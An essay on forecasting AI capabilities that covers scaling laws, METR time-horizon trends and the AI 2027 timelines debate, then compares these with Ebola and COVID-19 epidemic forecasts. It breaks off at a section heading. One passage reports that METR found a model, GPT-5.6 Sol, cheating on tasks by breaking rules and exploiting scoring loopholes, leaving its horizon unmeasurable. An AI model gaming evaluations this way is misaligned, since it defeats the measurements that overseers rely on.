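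The format of a test can also make scores harder to predict. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traced this problem in multiple-choice tests to the probability that models assign to wrong options. A larger model may become more confident in both the right answer and one particular wrong answer. Whether its score rises depends on which probability grows faster, and that can't be determined from its loss on ordinary text.

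*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) found that forecasting task accuracy from average loss discards useful information. It did better by training a neural network to predict accuracy from the probabilities of individual tokens and a model's earlier scores. This helps a developer who already has a partly trained model and its scores, but it is less useful for forecasting a model millions of times larger, because nobody has that model's token probabilities.

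Epoch AI's forecast also needs the scaling law to carry over from web text, on which DeepMind trained its models, to scientific papers. The evidence here is more encouraging. In *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, Vyas, Malach and Kakade found simple formulas relating the loss on one dataset to the loss on another, and these still worked at 20 times the largest compute used to fit them. But the formulas only predict one loss from another, so a forecaster still has to relate loss to research ability.

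I would expect these studies to have most bearing on short tasks with known answers.

### Reinforcement learning and compute at answer time

The Chinchilla law covers pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful outputs, such as a correct proof or a program that passes its tests. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) describes pretrained models as approximations of their data and remarks that reinforcement learning changes this again.

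A model rewarded for correct answers no longer has to write like a human. It may become much better at mathematics while its loss on human text stays the same or gets worse, and a judge might recognise its style within a paragraph. Neither change would count as progress in the Direct Approach's formula. The scaling law can still be accurate for pretraining, but forecasters can no longer use it to infer a finished system's ability.

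Compute at answer time causes a similar problem. The 6ND in the formula counts only training compute, so a model has the same N, D and L whether it works on a question for an hour or answers immediately. Davidson's model allowed for a trade between training compute and compute at answer time, but Barnett and Besiroglu's formula has no term for it.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter minimizes loss only for a fixed training budget. Many developers train smaller models on far more data because small models are cheaper to run. Their loss is higher than the compute-optimal curve predicts for their training compute, so even within pretraining a FLOP total no longer determines the loss.

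### Is the estimate an upper bound?

Researchers may spend years on the work behind a scientific paper, choosing a question, running experiments, abandoning some of them and noticing when a result looks wrong, but little of this appears in the text. A model could learn to write a convincing account of an experiment without being able to carry one out. So 5,600 tokens of convincing text don't necessarily show that a model is equally competent at long research work, especially if the judge can't repeat the experiment.

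Barnett and Besiroglu assume, as Alan Turing did in his imitation game, that a model is competent if a judge cannot tell its work from a human's. They allow the judge tools and unlimited time, which would expose many fabricated results, but their calculation reduces the judge's powers by a factor of 53. A judge who is easier to fool lowers the training requirement and brings the forecast date forward, even though the model's research ability is unchanged. This dependence on the judge is strange in a forecast of ability, and it accounts for the shift from 2033 to 2076 that Convergence Analysis found.

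Epoch AI's main defence is that the estimate is an upper bound, because imitating people perfectly is sufficient for human-level performance but not necessary. A program can play superb Go in a style no human would mistake for a person's, and AI might transform science long before it can pass for a scientist. Reinforcement learning and longer computation support this argument, since both can improve ability with less compute than ever closer imitation would take. Epoch AI thinks the true requirement is probably within a few orders of magnitude of the bound, so it shrinks the distance from 10²⁵ FLOP by two-sevenths on a logarithmic scale, a fraction chosen by judgement. A requirement of 10³² FLOP thus becomes 10³⁰.

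*Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023), a mostly favourable outside review, calls the result a conditional forecast of an upper bound on compute. One condition is that language behaves like a process with stable statistics, so that a long enough sample is representative. The reviewer wonders whether texts containing new scientific discoveries meet this condition. The reviewer also questions the constant slowdown, because judges who knew they were too cautious could correct for it, and doubts that the judge will always stop just past the chosen level of certainty, because a model might write almost perfectly but occasionally make a mistake that clearly identifies the text as its own.

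The defence answers the objection that developers may find a method that needs less compute, but not the objection about long research work. If a model can pass the test without being able to do research, the estimate is not an upper bound.

The bound also depends on E being the true entropy of human text. E is a fitted constant, and the fit can't separate the unpredictability of writing from errors that this kind of model would make at any size. Besiroglu and colleagues give E a standard error of 0.03, nearly twice the excess loss of 0.017 that the one-paper threshold allows. If the true entropy were 0.03 below the fitted value, a human judge with a slowdown of 53 would need at most about 3,100 tokens to identify the model, and no amount of training compute would let the model write a whole paper without being identified.

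## METR's time horizons and the AI 2027 forecasts

The Direct Approach must infer ability from prediction error, whereas METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, measures ability directly, as a time horizon. Forecasters can extrapolate the trend in time horizons. The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, did this for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research within about two years.

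### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering and AI research. The easiest, such as picking out which of four files is a script, take a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a physics simulation takes nine minutes, and the longest task takes 30 hours. Skilled professionals made timed attempts at most of the tasks, spending more than 2,500 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. For 21 tasks without such times, the researchers estimated the length.

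Each AI system then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a logistic curve to its results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. The horizon at 80% success is typically four to six times shorter. If it was five times shorter for o3, the curve implies that o3 has a 36% chance of success on a task of 220 minutes and 22% on a task of eight hours.

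The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an AI system can work unattended, since these systems usually finish much faster than people do. In a note on the metric's limits, METR (2026) also warns that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a manager can hand over every task shorter than two hours, because some work is only worth automating at 98% reliability or more. Horizons also vary by subject, and are 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software.

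Finally, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading system's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. The horizon doubled every 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240 days), from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3. They trusted this slope more than any single horizon, because tasks that were too hard would make every system's horizon come out too short but would hardly change the slope.

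### Three doubling times and three years

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and recalculated the trend for several starting dates. The table applies each doubling time to the measured 320-minute horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025. A work-month is 167 hours.

| Trend measured since | Doubling time | Growth over three years | Horizon in late 2028 |
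|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 48-fold | 1.5 work-months |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 330-fold | 11 work-months |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 5,300-fold | 14 work-years |

The fastest and slowest trends differ by a factor of 110 after three years. Errors in the starting value are minor by comparison. In March 2026, METR fixed a statistical mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models by up to a quarter. Correcting an error of that size delays the projected date of any later milestone by one to two months.

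The faster trends rest on less data. Kwa and colleagues had only seven leading models from 2024 and early 2025 and put little confidence in a trend based on them alone. The choice of tasks also affects the slope. On the enlarged task set, the estimated horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the line steeper although the models hadn't changed.

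Kwa and colleagues originally forecast when AI would reach a horizon of one work-month, about the time a new employee takes to start being useful. They projected mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide, or around 2027 if the faster trend of 2024–2025 continued. They said this interval leaves out most of their uncertainty, because it doesn't cover changes in the trend or differences between the test tasks and real work.

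METR's seven-month doubling time has had one small test on new data. It implied that time horizons would grow 2.7-fold between o3 and Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. On METR's newer task set, the horizon grew almost sixfold, from 2 hours to 12, doubling about every four months. The seven-month trend was too slow for that period, though two noisy measurements can't establish a new rate.

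### Exponential growth or an S-curve?

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve instead of an exponential to 15 of METR's time horizons. An S-curve grows almost exponentially at first, slows after an inflection point and levels off at a ceiling. METR had also fitted an S-curve and found an inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues put it on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

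They got a much closer fit, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340 for METR's exponential. But they acknowledge that the comparison is lopsided. They minimised the error in minutes, while METR minimised the error in the logarithm of minutes. A 20% error is 36 minutes on a three-hour horizon but less than half a second on a two-second horizon. Measuring the error in minutes therefore favours a curve that fits the last few models well, even if it fits the earlier ones badly.

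Ge and colleagues also gave a reason to expect slower growth. They modelled ability as the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for the reasoning that developers have trained into models since OpenAI's o1 in 2024. The product can look exponential for years if the newer technology takes off as the older one levels off. Their fit puts the inflection points at November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. After that, growth ends unless there is another breakthrough of the same size.

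That is a reasonable account of how an exponential trend could end, but the simple S-curve failed quickly. An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. METR's horizons were about an hour and three-quarters at that point, around June 2025, so the ceiling must be about three and a half hours. Opus 4.5, which Ge and colleagues did not include, had already reached 4 hours 49 minutes on the same set of tasks, although the interval ran from under two hours to over twenty. Opus 4.6 then reached 12 hours on the newer set.

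The two-curve model is harder to dismiss because its projection stays close to METR's until July 2026. Ge and colleagues claimed only that the data were consistent with progress levelling off. The title of their later conference version, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, is bolder than that claim.

Scott Alexander answered them in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He agrees that every exponential must flatten eventually, but objects to assuming it will do so just as somebody analyses it. He compares the S-curve paper with official forecasts of solar power, in which forecasters kept predicting that growth would level off while it continued. He argues that someone who doesn't understand what drives a trend should expect it to last about as long again as it already has. If AI has been scaling for seven years, the chance that the trend ends within s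 more years is s/(7 + s), which is 22% for two years and 50% for seven.

The rule's result depends heavily on the start date chosen for the trend. Alexander uses 2019. If the trend changed in 2024, as METR's doubling times suggest, the present trend was only about two years old when he wrote, and the chance that it ends within two years rises to 50%. The rule also applies only to people who know nothing about the cause of the trend, and forecasters know something about the growth of compute.

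METR's time horizon data alone can't establish the shape of the trend. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted the data with a straight exponential, two curves that allow faster growth and one that levels off. The fits were too similar to choose between, but the curves lead to very different forecasts, so forecasters have to choose based on their prior beliefs.

### Where compute comes in

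METR plots time horizons against dates rather than FLOP. Extending its trend line to 2029 therefore assumes that whatever drove the growth, including spending on chips, will keep growing as before, so the forecast depends on compute even if the forecaster never mentions it.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, made this dependence explicit. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithmic progress depends on how much compute researchers have for experiments. If horizons and compute have both grown at steady rates, it follows that

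growth of horizon = γ × (1 + r) × growth of compute

where the growth rates are logarithmic. γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%, and r is the growth of algorithmic efficiency relative to the growth of compute. Their estimate of γ is 0.45, and earlier work on OpenAI put r at about 0.95, so horizons grow nearly as fast as compute. If compute growth halves, so does horizon growth.

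They then used OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under these projections, a one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen after compute growth slows.

The evidence for a constant γ is thin. Whitfill and colleagues checked it on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share training methods. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute over four orders of magnitude, but levelled off somewhat at the top. If that levelling off is real, the slowdown in compute growth delays a one-week horizon by seven years instead of two.

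A slowdown could also come from how developers divide their compute. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* attributes some of the recent speed to reinforcement learning, and forecasts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once it takes a large share of spending. Developers can multiply reinforcement learning spending quickly while it is small, but after that it can grow only as fast as their total budget.

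Whitfill and colleagues assume that extra researchers, human or AI, do nothing to speed up algorithmic progress, because compute for experiments is the bottleneck. If the model includes the contribution of human researchers, halving compute growth still cuts horizon growth by 45%, instead of 50%. The AI 2027 forecasts, by contrast, depend on the possibility that AI systems speed up progress by doing research themselves. The supply of researchers may then grow much faster than any company can hire, and horizon growth could speed up even as compute growth slows.

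### The AI 2027 timelines model

In the *AI 2027* scenario, a company has a superhuman coder by March 2027. This is an AI system that does the programming in AI research about 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, and cheaply enough for the company to run 30 copies per human engineer. The definition doesn't require it to choose which experiments are worth running. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and several co-authors published a separate timelines forecast to support the date.

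Their simpler method extends METR's trend from an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes in early 2025. The forecaster chooses the horizon that a superhuman coder would need, which Lifland thought might be years of human work because METR's tasks are tidier than real projects. The forecaster also chooses a doubling time, with a central value of about 4.5 months, and a shape for the curve. Every doubling takes equally long if the curve is exponential, while each takes 10% less time than the one before if it is superexponential. The model then speeds up progress further as AI systems begin to help with research, much as Davidson's model does.

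In Lifland's other method, he and his co-authors estimated when AI would match the best people on a set of research-engineering tasks. They then added time for each gap between those tasks and real work, such as larger codebases and vaguer goals.

With Lifland's inputs, the two methods gave medians of 2027 and 2028. His overall judgement was 2030, because he allowed for delays that neither method covered. Kokotajlo's median was 2028. Both men helped write the scenario set in 2027, but they thought a later date more likely than not.

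Two main arguments support the superexponential version. An AI system as capable as a person at everything would have no upper limit to its horizon, at least by some definitions, and a horizon that keeps doubling at a constant rate would never become unlimited. People also don't seem to need a new set of skills to go from one-year projects to two-year projects, so later doublings may be easier. In its note, METR calls the argument about unlimited horizons a good one but says there is little data on how fast the growth would accelerate.

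### titotal's critique and the reply

In June 2025, a blogger who writes as titotal published a long critique of the timelines forecast after working through its code. A central objection concerns the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each one after it is 10% shorter, then n doublings take

45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

This never exceeds 45 months, however large n is, so the horizon becomes infinite within that time from any starting point. The table shows how long each version takes to reach an 80% horizon of one work-month if AI does not speed up AI research.

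| Starting horizon | Equal doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 42 months | 28 months |
| 1 minute | 60 months | 34 months |
| 1 second | 86 months | 39 months |

The forecast date depends mostly on whether the forecaster assumes exponential growth, in which every doubling of the time horizon takes the same time, or superexponential growth, in which each doubling is faster than the last. Making the starting horizon 900 times shorter adds nearly four years to the exponential forecast but only 11 months to the superexponential one. Raising the horizon required for a superhuman coder from one work-month to a hundred work-years adds 46 months to the exponential forecast and 11 to the superexponential one. Both the measured horizon and the required one therefore have little influence on the superexponential date.

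titotal also asked what could cause such growth. With the median settings, AI systems go from handling projects of a thousand work-years to projects of ten thousand in about five weeks. The supply of chips and data would barely change in that time, and the model counts the contribution of AI researchers separately. Comparing AI with people doesn't explain it, titotal argued. A person on a very long project can go back to university or find a mentor, while an AI system would have to become a new model, which takes longer than five weeks to train.

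Another objection was that the model accounted for AI's help with research by multiplying the pace of all progress by a factor that grows with AI ability. Running the model backwards then makes past progress much slower than it was. As a simple fix, titotal suggested adding AI's contribution to the human one and letting only AI's part grow exponentially, so that the human part remains when the model is run backwards. titotal also showed that several differently shaped curves could fit the same historical points and lead to very different dates.

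Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 under their policy of rewarding people who find mistakes. They agreed that the forecast contained errors and that they had communicated some things badly. Lifland apologised for a graph that had circulated as the forecast but came from a simplified version that left out AI's help with research. They maintained that a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility. At first they did not expect the corrections to change their median much, but Lifland later said the change might be significant.

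He also conceded that so many free parameters are a reason to distrust the forecast, but he did not think anyone could forecast human-level AI by simple extrapolation alone. He defended the model as a way to make a best guess about each factor, and said building it had changed his own views and Kokotajlo's. A commenter replied that informed people's intuitions are a different kind of evidence from a trend backed by data, and that readers had mistaken the intuitions for such a trend.

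titotal is right about the mathematics, and Lifland and Kokotajlo did not really dispute it. Their remaining claim, that 2027 was possible, is much weaker than a median date and needs no simulation. titotal's own conclusion was that people should make plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. As another participant pointed out, such plans would have to cover an arrival in 2027 as well.

### The AI Futures Model and its revisions

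The AI Futures Project released a new version, the AI Futures Model, in December 2025. It forecasts when an automated coder will arrive, meaning a system that could replace the whole programming staff of a leading AI company. The model relates time horizons to effective compute rather than calendar time, so slower growth in compute makes the forecast date later. It also represents AI research in more detail. In the model, AI systems first take over programming and later take over deciding which experiments to run. Both speed up algorithmic progress, although the compute available for experiments limits the gain.

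Forecasters still have to choose the shape of the curve. A setting called the doubling difficulty growth factor determines how much harder or easier each doubling of the horizon is than the last. According to METR's note, varying this setting alone within a plausible range moves the forecast date of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050. Nobody can measure it yet, because it will take many more doublings to clearly distinguish an exponential curve from a gently accelerating one.

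The new model put full automation of programming about three years later than the old one, mainly because its makers now expected less help from AI before that point. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032. In April 2026 both moved their medians about a year and a half earlier, to mid-2028 and mid-2030. Within a year, the two forecasters had pushed their dates back and then brought them most of the way forward again, partly in response to revised horizon measurements.

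In early 2026 the group also graded the predictions that *AI 2027* had made for 2025. It found that most of the qualitative predictions were on track, but that progress on the quantitative ones had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, the scenario predicted that AI systems would score 85% on a standard test of software repairs by mid-2025, and the best reached about 75% that summer. At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's superhuman coder would arrive 35 months after publication instead of 23, in March 2028 rather than March 2027.

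The AI 2027 forecasters graded their own predictions, as Kurzweil did, but they gave themselves a lower mark and published the numbers. The grading covers only the early part of the scenario, when AI was supposed to contribute little to research, so it can't show whether the acceleration that the later dates depend on will happen.

### When the measurements run out

METR's measurements have become less reliable just as forecasters want more from them. The enlarged task set has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. No task exceeds 30 hours, so a horizon of a month or a year is beyond anything METR has measured. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) see no reason to expect the relationship between task length and difficulty to stay the same at those lengths.

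Nguyen and Fithian had found that each doubling of task length doesn't add the same amount of difficulty, even within the existing tasks. For AI systems, tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard as tasks that take 30 minutes, whereas difficulty rises steadily on either side of that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute the exponential trend, but they object to treating every doubling as an equal step.

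Small numbers of tasks have made horizon estimates unreliable before. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of the tasks of one to two hours, but METR estimated its horizon at 59 minutes because its failures on all the tasks of two to four hours pulled the fitted curve down.

Failing easy tasks can also lengthen a model's measured time horizon. In an analysis of its own methods, METR (2026) changed every failure by Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success, and the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. With no failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve could drop more steeply, so it crossed 50% earlier. Leaving out the tasks METR had made public cut the horizon to about 7 hours. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often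 a factor of two in either direction.

Time horizons also depend on whose completion times are used. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the human times come from a small, biased sample. Kwa and colleagues had found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the people who maintained it. AI horizons would be shorter by a similar factor if they were based on the maintainers' times, and any milestone would arrive 10 to 18 months later at the post-2023 rate. The slope of the trend would stay the same if the factor were the same for tasks of every length, but nobody has shown that it is.

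A different problem ended the usual measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same way. Cheating here means breaking the rules of a task or exploiting a loophole in its scoring. R&D World reports three values for Sol's 50% horizon:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
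| Leave them out | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours |

Excluding the cheating attempts removed data for some of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR did not consider any of the three values a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the lowest value puts Sol level with Opus 4.6, an older model. The highest already exceeds the one-month horizon that Kwa and colleagues projected for 2029.

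The lowest and highest values differ by 4.6 doublings, which is 13 months of progress at the fastest rate in METR's January table and two and a half years at the slowest. The choice of scoring rule can therefore shift the forecast by more than most of the statistical choices described above. The usual rule of counting cheating as failure is sensible, since a programmer who fakes a test result hasn't done the work, but a model that cheats on a task might have been able to complete it honestly.

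### METR's results of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying *MIT Technology Review*, reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially but that AI systems remain weaker at judgement than at programming. When METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

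In the AI Futures Model, AI systems take over programming first and research judgement later. Developers can use reinforcement learning to improve programming because code can be tested quickly, but they have no equally quick test for a good choice of research direction. If judgement improves more slowly, an automated coder could arrive on schedule without research speeding up as forecast.

Another METR study, published two weeks earlier, supports the opposite conclusion. From August to October, its researchers examined internal data at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They were confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause, and very tentatively attributed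 about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts this acceleration several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

If METR's estimate is right, it is the best evidence so far for the feedback that Davidson and the AI Futures Project built into their models, and evidence against Whitfill and colleagues' assumption that only compute matters. But outsiders can't check the estimate, because the published report leaves out most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic removed it, saying it could help competitors. METR also warned that the index behind the estimate covers easily verified tasks, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up.

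The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the forecasts with data on AI systems' work inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that the length of real research tasks AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied. His finding and METR's are compatible if AI is improving quickly on tasks with clear answers and slowly on the rest of the job. But his comparison covers only four months, and he had no similar data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration.

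## Epidemic forecasts: Ebola in 2014 and COVID-19

Nobody can yet check a forecast of human-level AI against the event itself. Epidemiologists also extrapolate exponential growth, but they learn within weeks how accurate their forecasts were, and they understand what drives the growth they study much better than AI forecasters do. Their record is therefore a useful guide to how long such an extrapolation can stay accurate.

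### Two ways to forecast an epidemic

A compartment model divides a population into groups and calculates how many people move from one group to another each day. The simplest is the SIR model. S is the number of people who can still catch the disease, I is the number who have it and can pass it on, and R is the number who have recovered or died. For a population of N people,

dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

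dR/dt = γI

Here β is the number of people one infected person would infect each day if everyone else were susceptible, and γ is the share of infected people who stop being infectious each day. The average infection lasts 1/γ days, so one case in a fully susceptible population infects β/γ people on average. This number is called the basic reproduction number, R₀, and the disease spreads if it is above 1.

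Suppose ten people in a city of a million have a disease that stays infectious for five days (γ = 0.2), and each infects 0.4 people a day. R₀ is then 2. At first the number of infectious people doubles every three and a half days, and it reaches about 4,000 after 30 days. It stops growing once half the city has caught the disease, because each case then infects only one other person on average. By the end, about 80% of the city has had the disease.

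If the true value of β is 0.44 instead of 0.4, about 13,000 people are infected on day 30, so a 10% error in one input produces a threefold error in the forecast. The same 10% error changes the predicted date of reaching 4,000 infections by only five days. Compute-based forecasts of AI also predict a date, so input errors affect them less in the same way, as long as the growth continues.

The other common method is to fit a curve without modelling transmission. The forecaster picks a shape that past epidemics have followed, such as a bell curve for daily deaths or an S-curve for the running total, and adjusts its height, width and timing until it matches the data so far. This is quick and needs no estimate of β or γ. But the shape includes a peak and a decline, so the forecaster has assumed that the epidemic will end and is only estimating when.

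### Ebola in Liberia and Sierra Leone

In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, 2014), which projected the epidemic in West Africa using a compartment model in a spreadsheet. The model used incubation and infectious periods from earlier outbreaks and divided patients into those in treatment units, those at home with some protection for the people around them, and those with no effective isolation.

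In the projection, an infectious person without isolation infected 0.3 others a day, against 0.02 in a treatment unit and 0.03 at home with protection. Over six infectious days, those rates produce 1.8, 0.12 and 0.18 new cases. In Meltzer and colleagues' scenario for Liberia, 82% of patients had no effective isolation in late August, so the average patient infected about 1.5 others. If 70% of patients were isolated, the average would fall to about 0.65 and the epidemic would die out. Althaus (2014), in *Estimating the Reproduction Number of Ebola Virus (EBOV) During the 2014 Outbreak*, fitted a separate model and got 1.59 for Liberia, close to the 1.5 in Meltzer and colleagues' scenario.

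By the end of August, Liberia and Sierra Leone had reported about 2,900 cases, and the total was doubling roughly every 20 days. Meltzer and colleagues projected 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015 if nobody stepped up the response and people did not change their behaviour. They thought health workers were missing many cases. Experts estimated that 2.5 times as many hospital beds were in use as the model implied, so Meltzer and colleagues multiplied their projection by 2.5 and got 1.4 million. Kane's report for PBS NewsHour led with the larger number.

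The CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015) compares the projections for late December with the reported cases. The US government fact sheet *West Africa* (2015) gives the World Health Organization's counts for January.

| Place and date | Projected without further intervention | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Liberia, 27 December 2014 | 226,000 | 8,012 |
| Sierra Leone, 27 December 2014 | 7,600 | 9,409 |
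| Both countries, 20–21 January 2015 | 550,000 | 18,818 |

The January projection was 29 times the reported count. That gap does not by itself refute the projection, which depended on a condition that did not hold. CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015) lists new treatment units, home care kits and education campaigns, along with large changes in behaviour. Meltzer and colleagues had stated the condition in advance and written that their higher projections would become "very unlikely" as the response grew. They had also suggested limiting projections to about three months, and January was nearly five months beyond their data.

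This defence works for Liberia but not for Sierra Leone, which also had help and still reported 24% more cases than the projection without it. Better reporting could explain the excess. CDC lowered its correction for missed cases in Sierra Leone from 2.5 to 2.0, and an improvement in reporting of that size would raise the reported count by up to 25%. If better reporting does explain the excess, the true number of cases was about what the model had projected with no extra help, and the response had achieved almost nothing there by December. If not, the model's growth rate for Sierra Leone was too low. In a check on about two weeks of new data, the model was already 9% too high for Liberia and 8% too low for Sierra Leone. These errors were small, but they were in the same directions as the later ones.

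The gap in Liberia also doesn't show that the model was right about what would have happened without the response. To test that, someone would have to run the original model with the measured number of isolated patients and check whether it reproduced the decline. When the CDC refitted the model in January 2015, it kept the transmission rates but chose the share of patients in each group to match the reported cases, and a model fitted that way can match a decline whatever caused it.

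CDC's director, Tom Frieden, presented the projection as a call for action. According to Kane, he said that "a surge now can break the back of the epidemic". Meltzer and colleagues had calculated that each month of delay would roughly triple the number of daily cases at the peak. The dates don't fit well with the idea that publishing the projection stopped it from coming true, because weekly cases in Liberia peaked in mid-September, before CDC published. The report can't have caused the peak, but it may have helped to sustain the response.

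Other forecasters could not see the change clearly as it happened. At the start of September, Althaus found that transmission in Sierra Leone might have fallen to about one new infection per case by July, but saw no sign of a decline in Liberia. The opposite then happened in both countries. By the end of October, Shaman, Yang and Kandula (2014), in *Inference and Forecast of the Current West African Ebola Outbreak*, had found some evidence of slower growth in Liberia. On 20 November, two months after the peak, Chowell, Simonsen and colleagues (2014), in *Is West Africa Approaching a Catastrophic Phase*, still reported that different models gave different answers for Liberia.

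### IHME's curve for COVID-19

In the spring of 2020, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington produced one of the most widely cited American forecasts of COVID-19. Its researchers initially fitted a bell-shaped curve to daily deaths, using places where deaths had already peaked, such as Wuhan, to estimate when they would peak elsewhere. In early April their central forecast was about 60,000 American deaths by August. The country passed that total before the end of April.

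A symmetrical bell requires deaths to fall as fast as they rose. In the United States they fell much more slowly, because restrictions held transmission near one new infection per case instead of stopping it. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) objected to fitted curves in general on these grounds in *Predictability*. They wrote about logistic and Gompertz curves, two kinds of S-curve, which cannot reproduce the months-long plateaus seen in Spain and Italy or allow for an epidemic that slows down without stopping. Both points apply equally to IHME's bell.

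In *A case study in model failure*, Chin, Samia and colleagues examined predictions of daily deaths in New York state from four models, including IHME's, because they were concerned that such forecasts had misled decision-makers. IHME changed its method. By October, Reiner, Barber and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling COVID-19 scenarios for the United States*, were projecting several scenarios with an SEIR model, a compartment model that adds a group E for people who have caught the disease but can't yet pass it on.

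### Why early data cannot date the peak

A compartment model at least allows for an epidemic that slows without stopping. Castro and colleagues showed that it still can't say in advance which will happen. They added a fourth group to the SIR model for people confined at home. Susceptible people enter confinement at a rate q and leave it at a rate p, either because they have essential jobs or because they break the rules. In the long run, the number of people each case infects is

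R₀ × p / (p + q)

If the reproduction number under lockdown is below 1, the lockdown stops the epidemic. If it is above 1, growth slows and then becomes exponential again at a lower rate, until too few uninfected people remain to sustain it. The infection curve bends in both cases, so a bend does not show that the epidemic is coming under control.

Castro and colleagues fitted the model to Spanish data up to 29 March 2020, 18 days after schools closed. The model matched the past data closely, but its 95% interval for the future included both a flattening curve and continued exponential growth. It gave a 26% chance that the lockdown would produce a peak. In their median fit, 0.7% of confined people left confinement each day, and each case would infect about two others. If 0.3% had left each day, with the other values unchanged, each case would have infected fewer than one other person and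 the epidemic would have ended.

Spain's cases peaked around 18 April. The 26% estimate could still have been right, because it applied only to the rules in place before the government closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March. Knowing when cases peaked did not help much in predicting when the epidemic would end. Three weeks after the peak, the date on which active cases would fall below 1,000 was still uncertain by about three months. When the model was fitted on the day of the peak, the real numbers diverged from its most likely forecast after about two weeks.

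Better data would not have solved the problem. Castro and colleagues generated an artificial epidemic from their own equations, with no missing cases and no random noise, and fitted the model to its growth phase. The range of possible futures remained wide, and adding more days of data did not always narrow it, because the effect of a small difference in a fitted rate grows exponentially with the length of the forecast.

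Chance also limits how precise a forecast can be. *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases* considers a forecaster who knows the average rates perfectly and faces an outbreak that is bound to die out. Even then, if each case infects more than about 0.41 others on average, the standard deviation of the outbreak's final size is larger than its mean. This limit matters most for small outbreaks, where a few unlucky infections can change the outcome.

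### Scoring the forecasters every week

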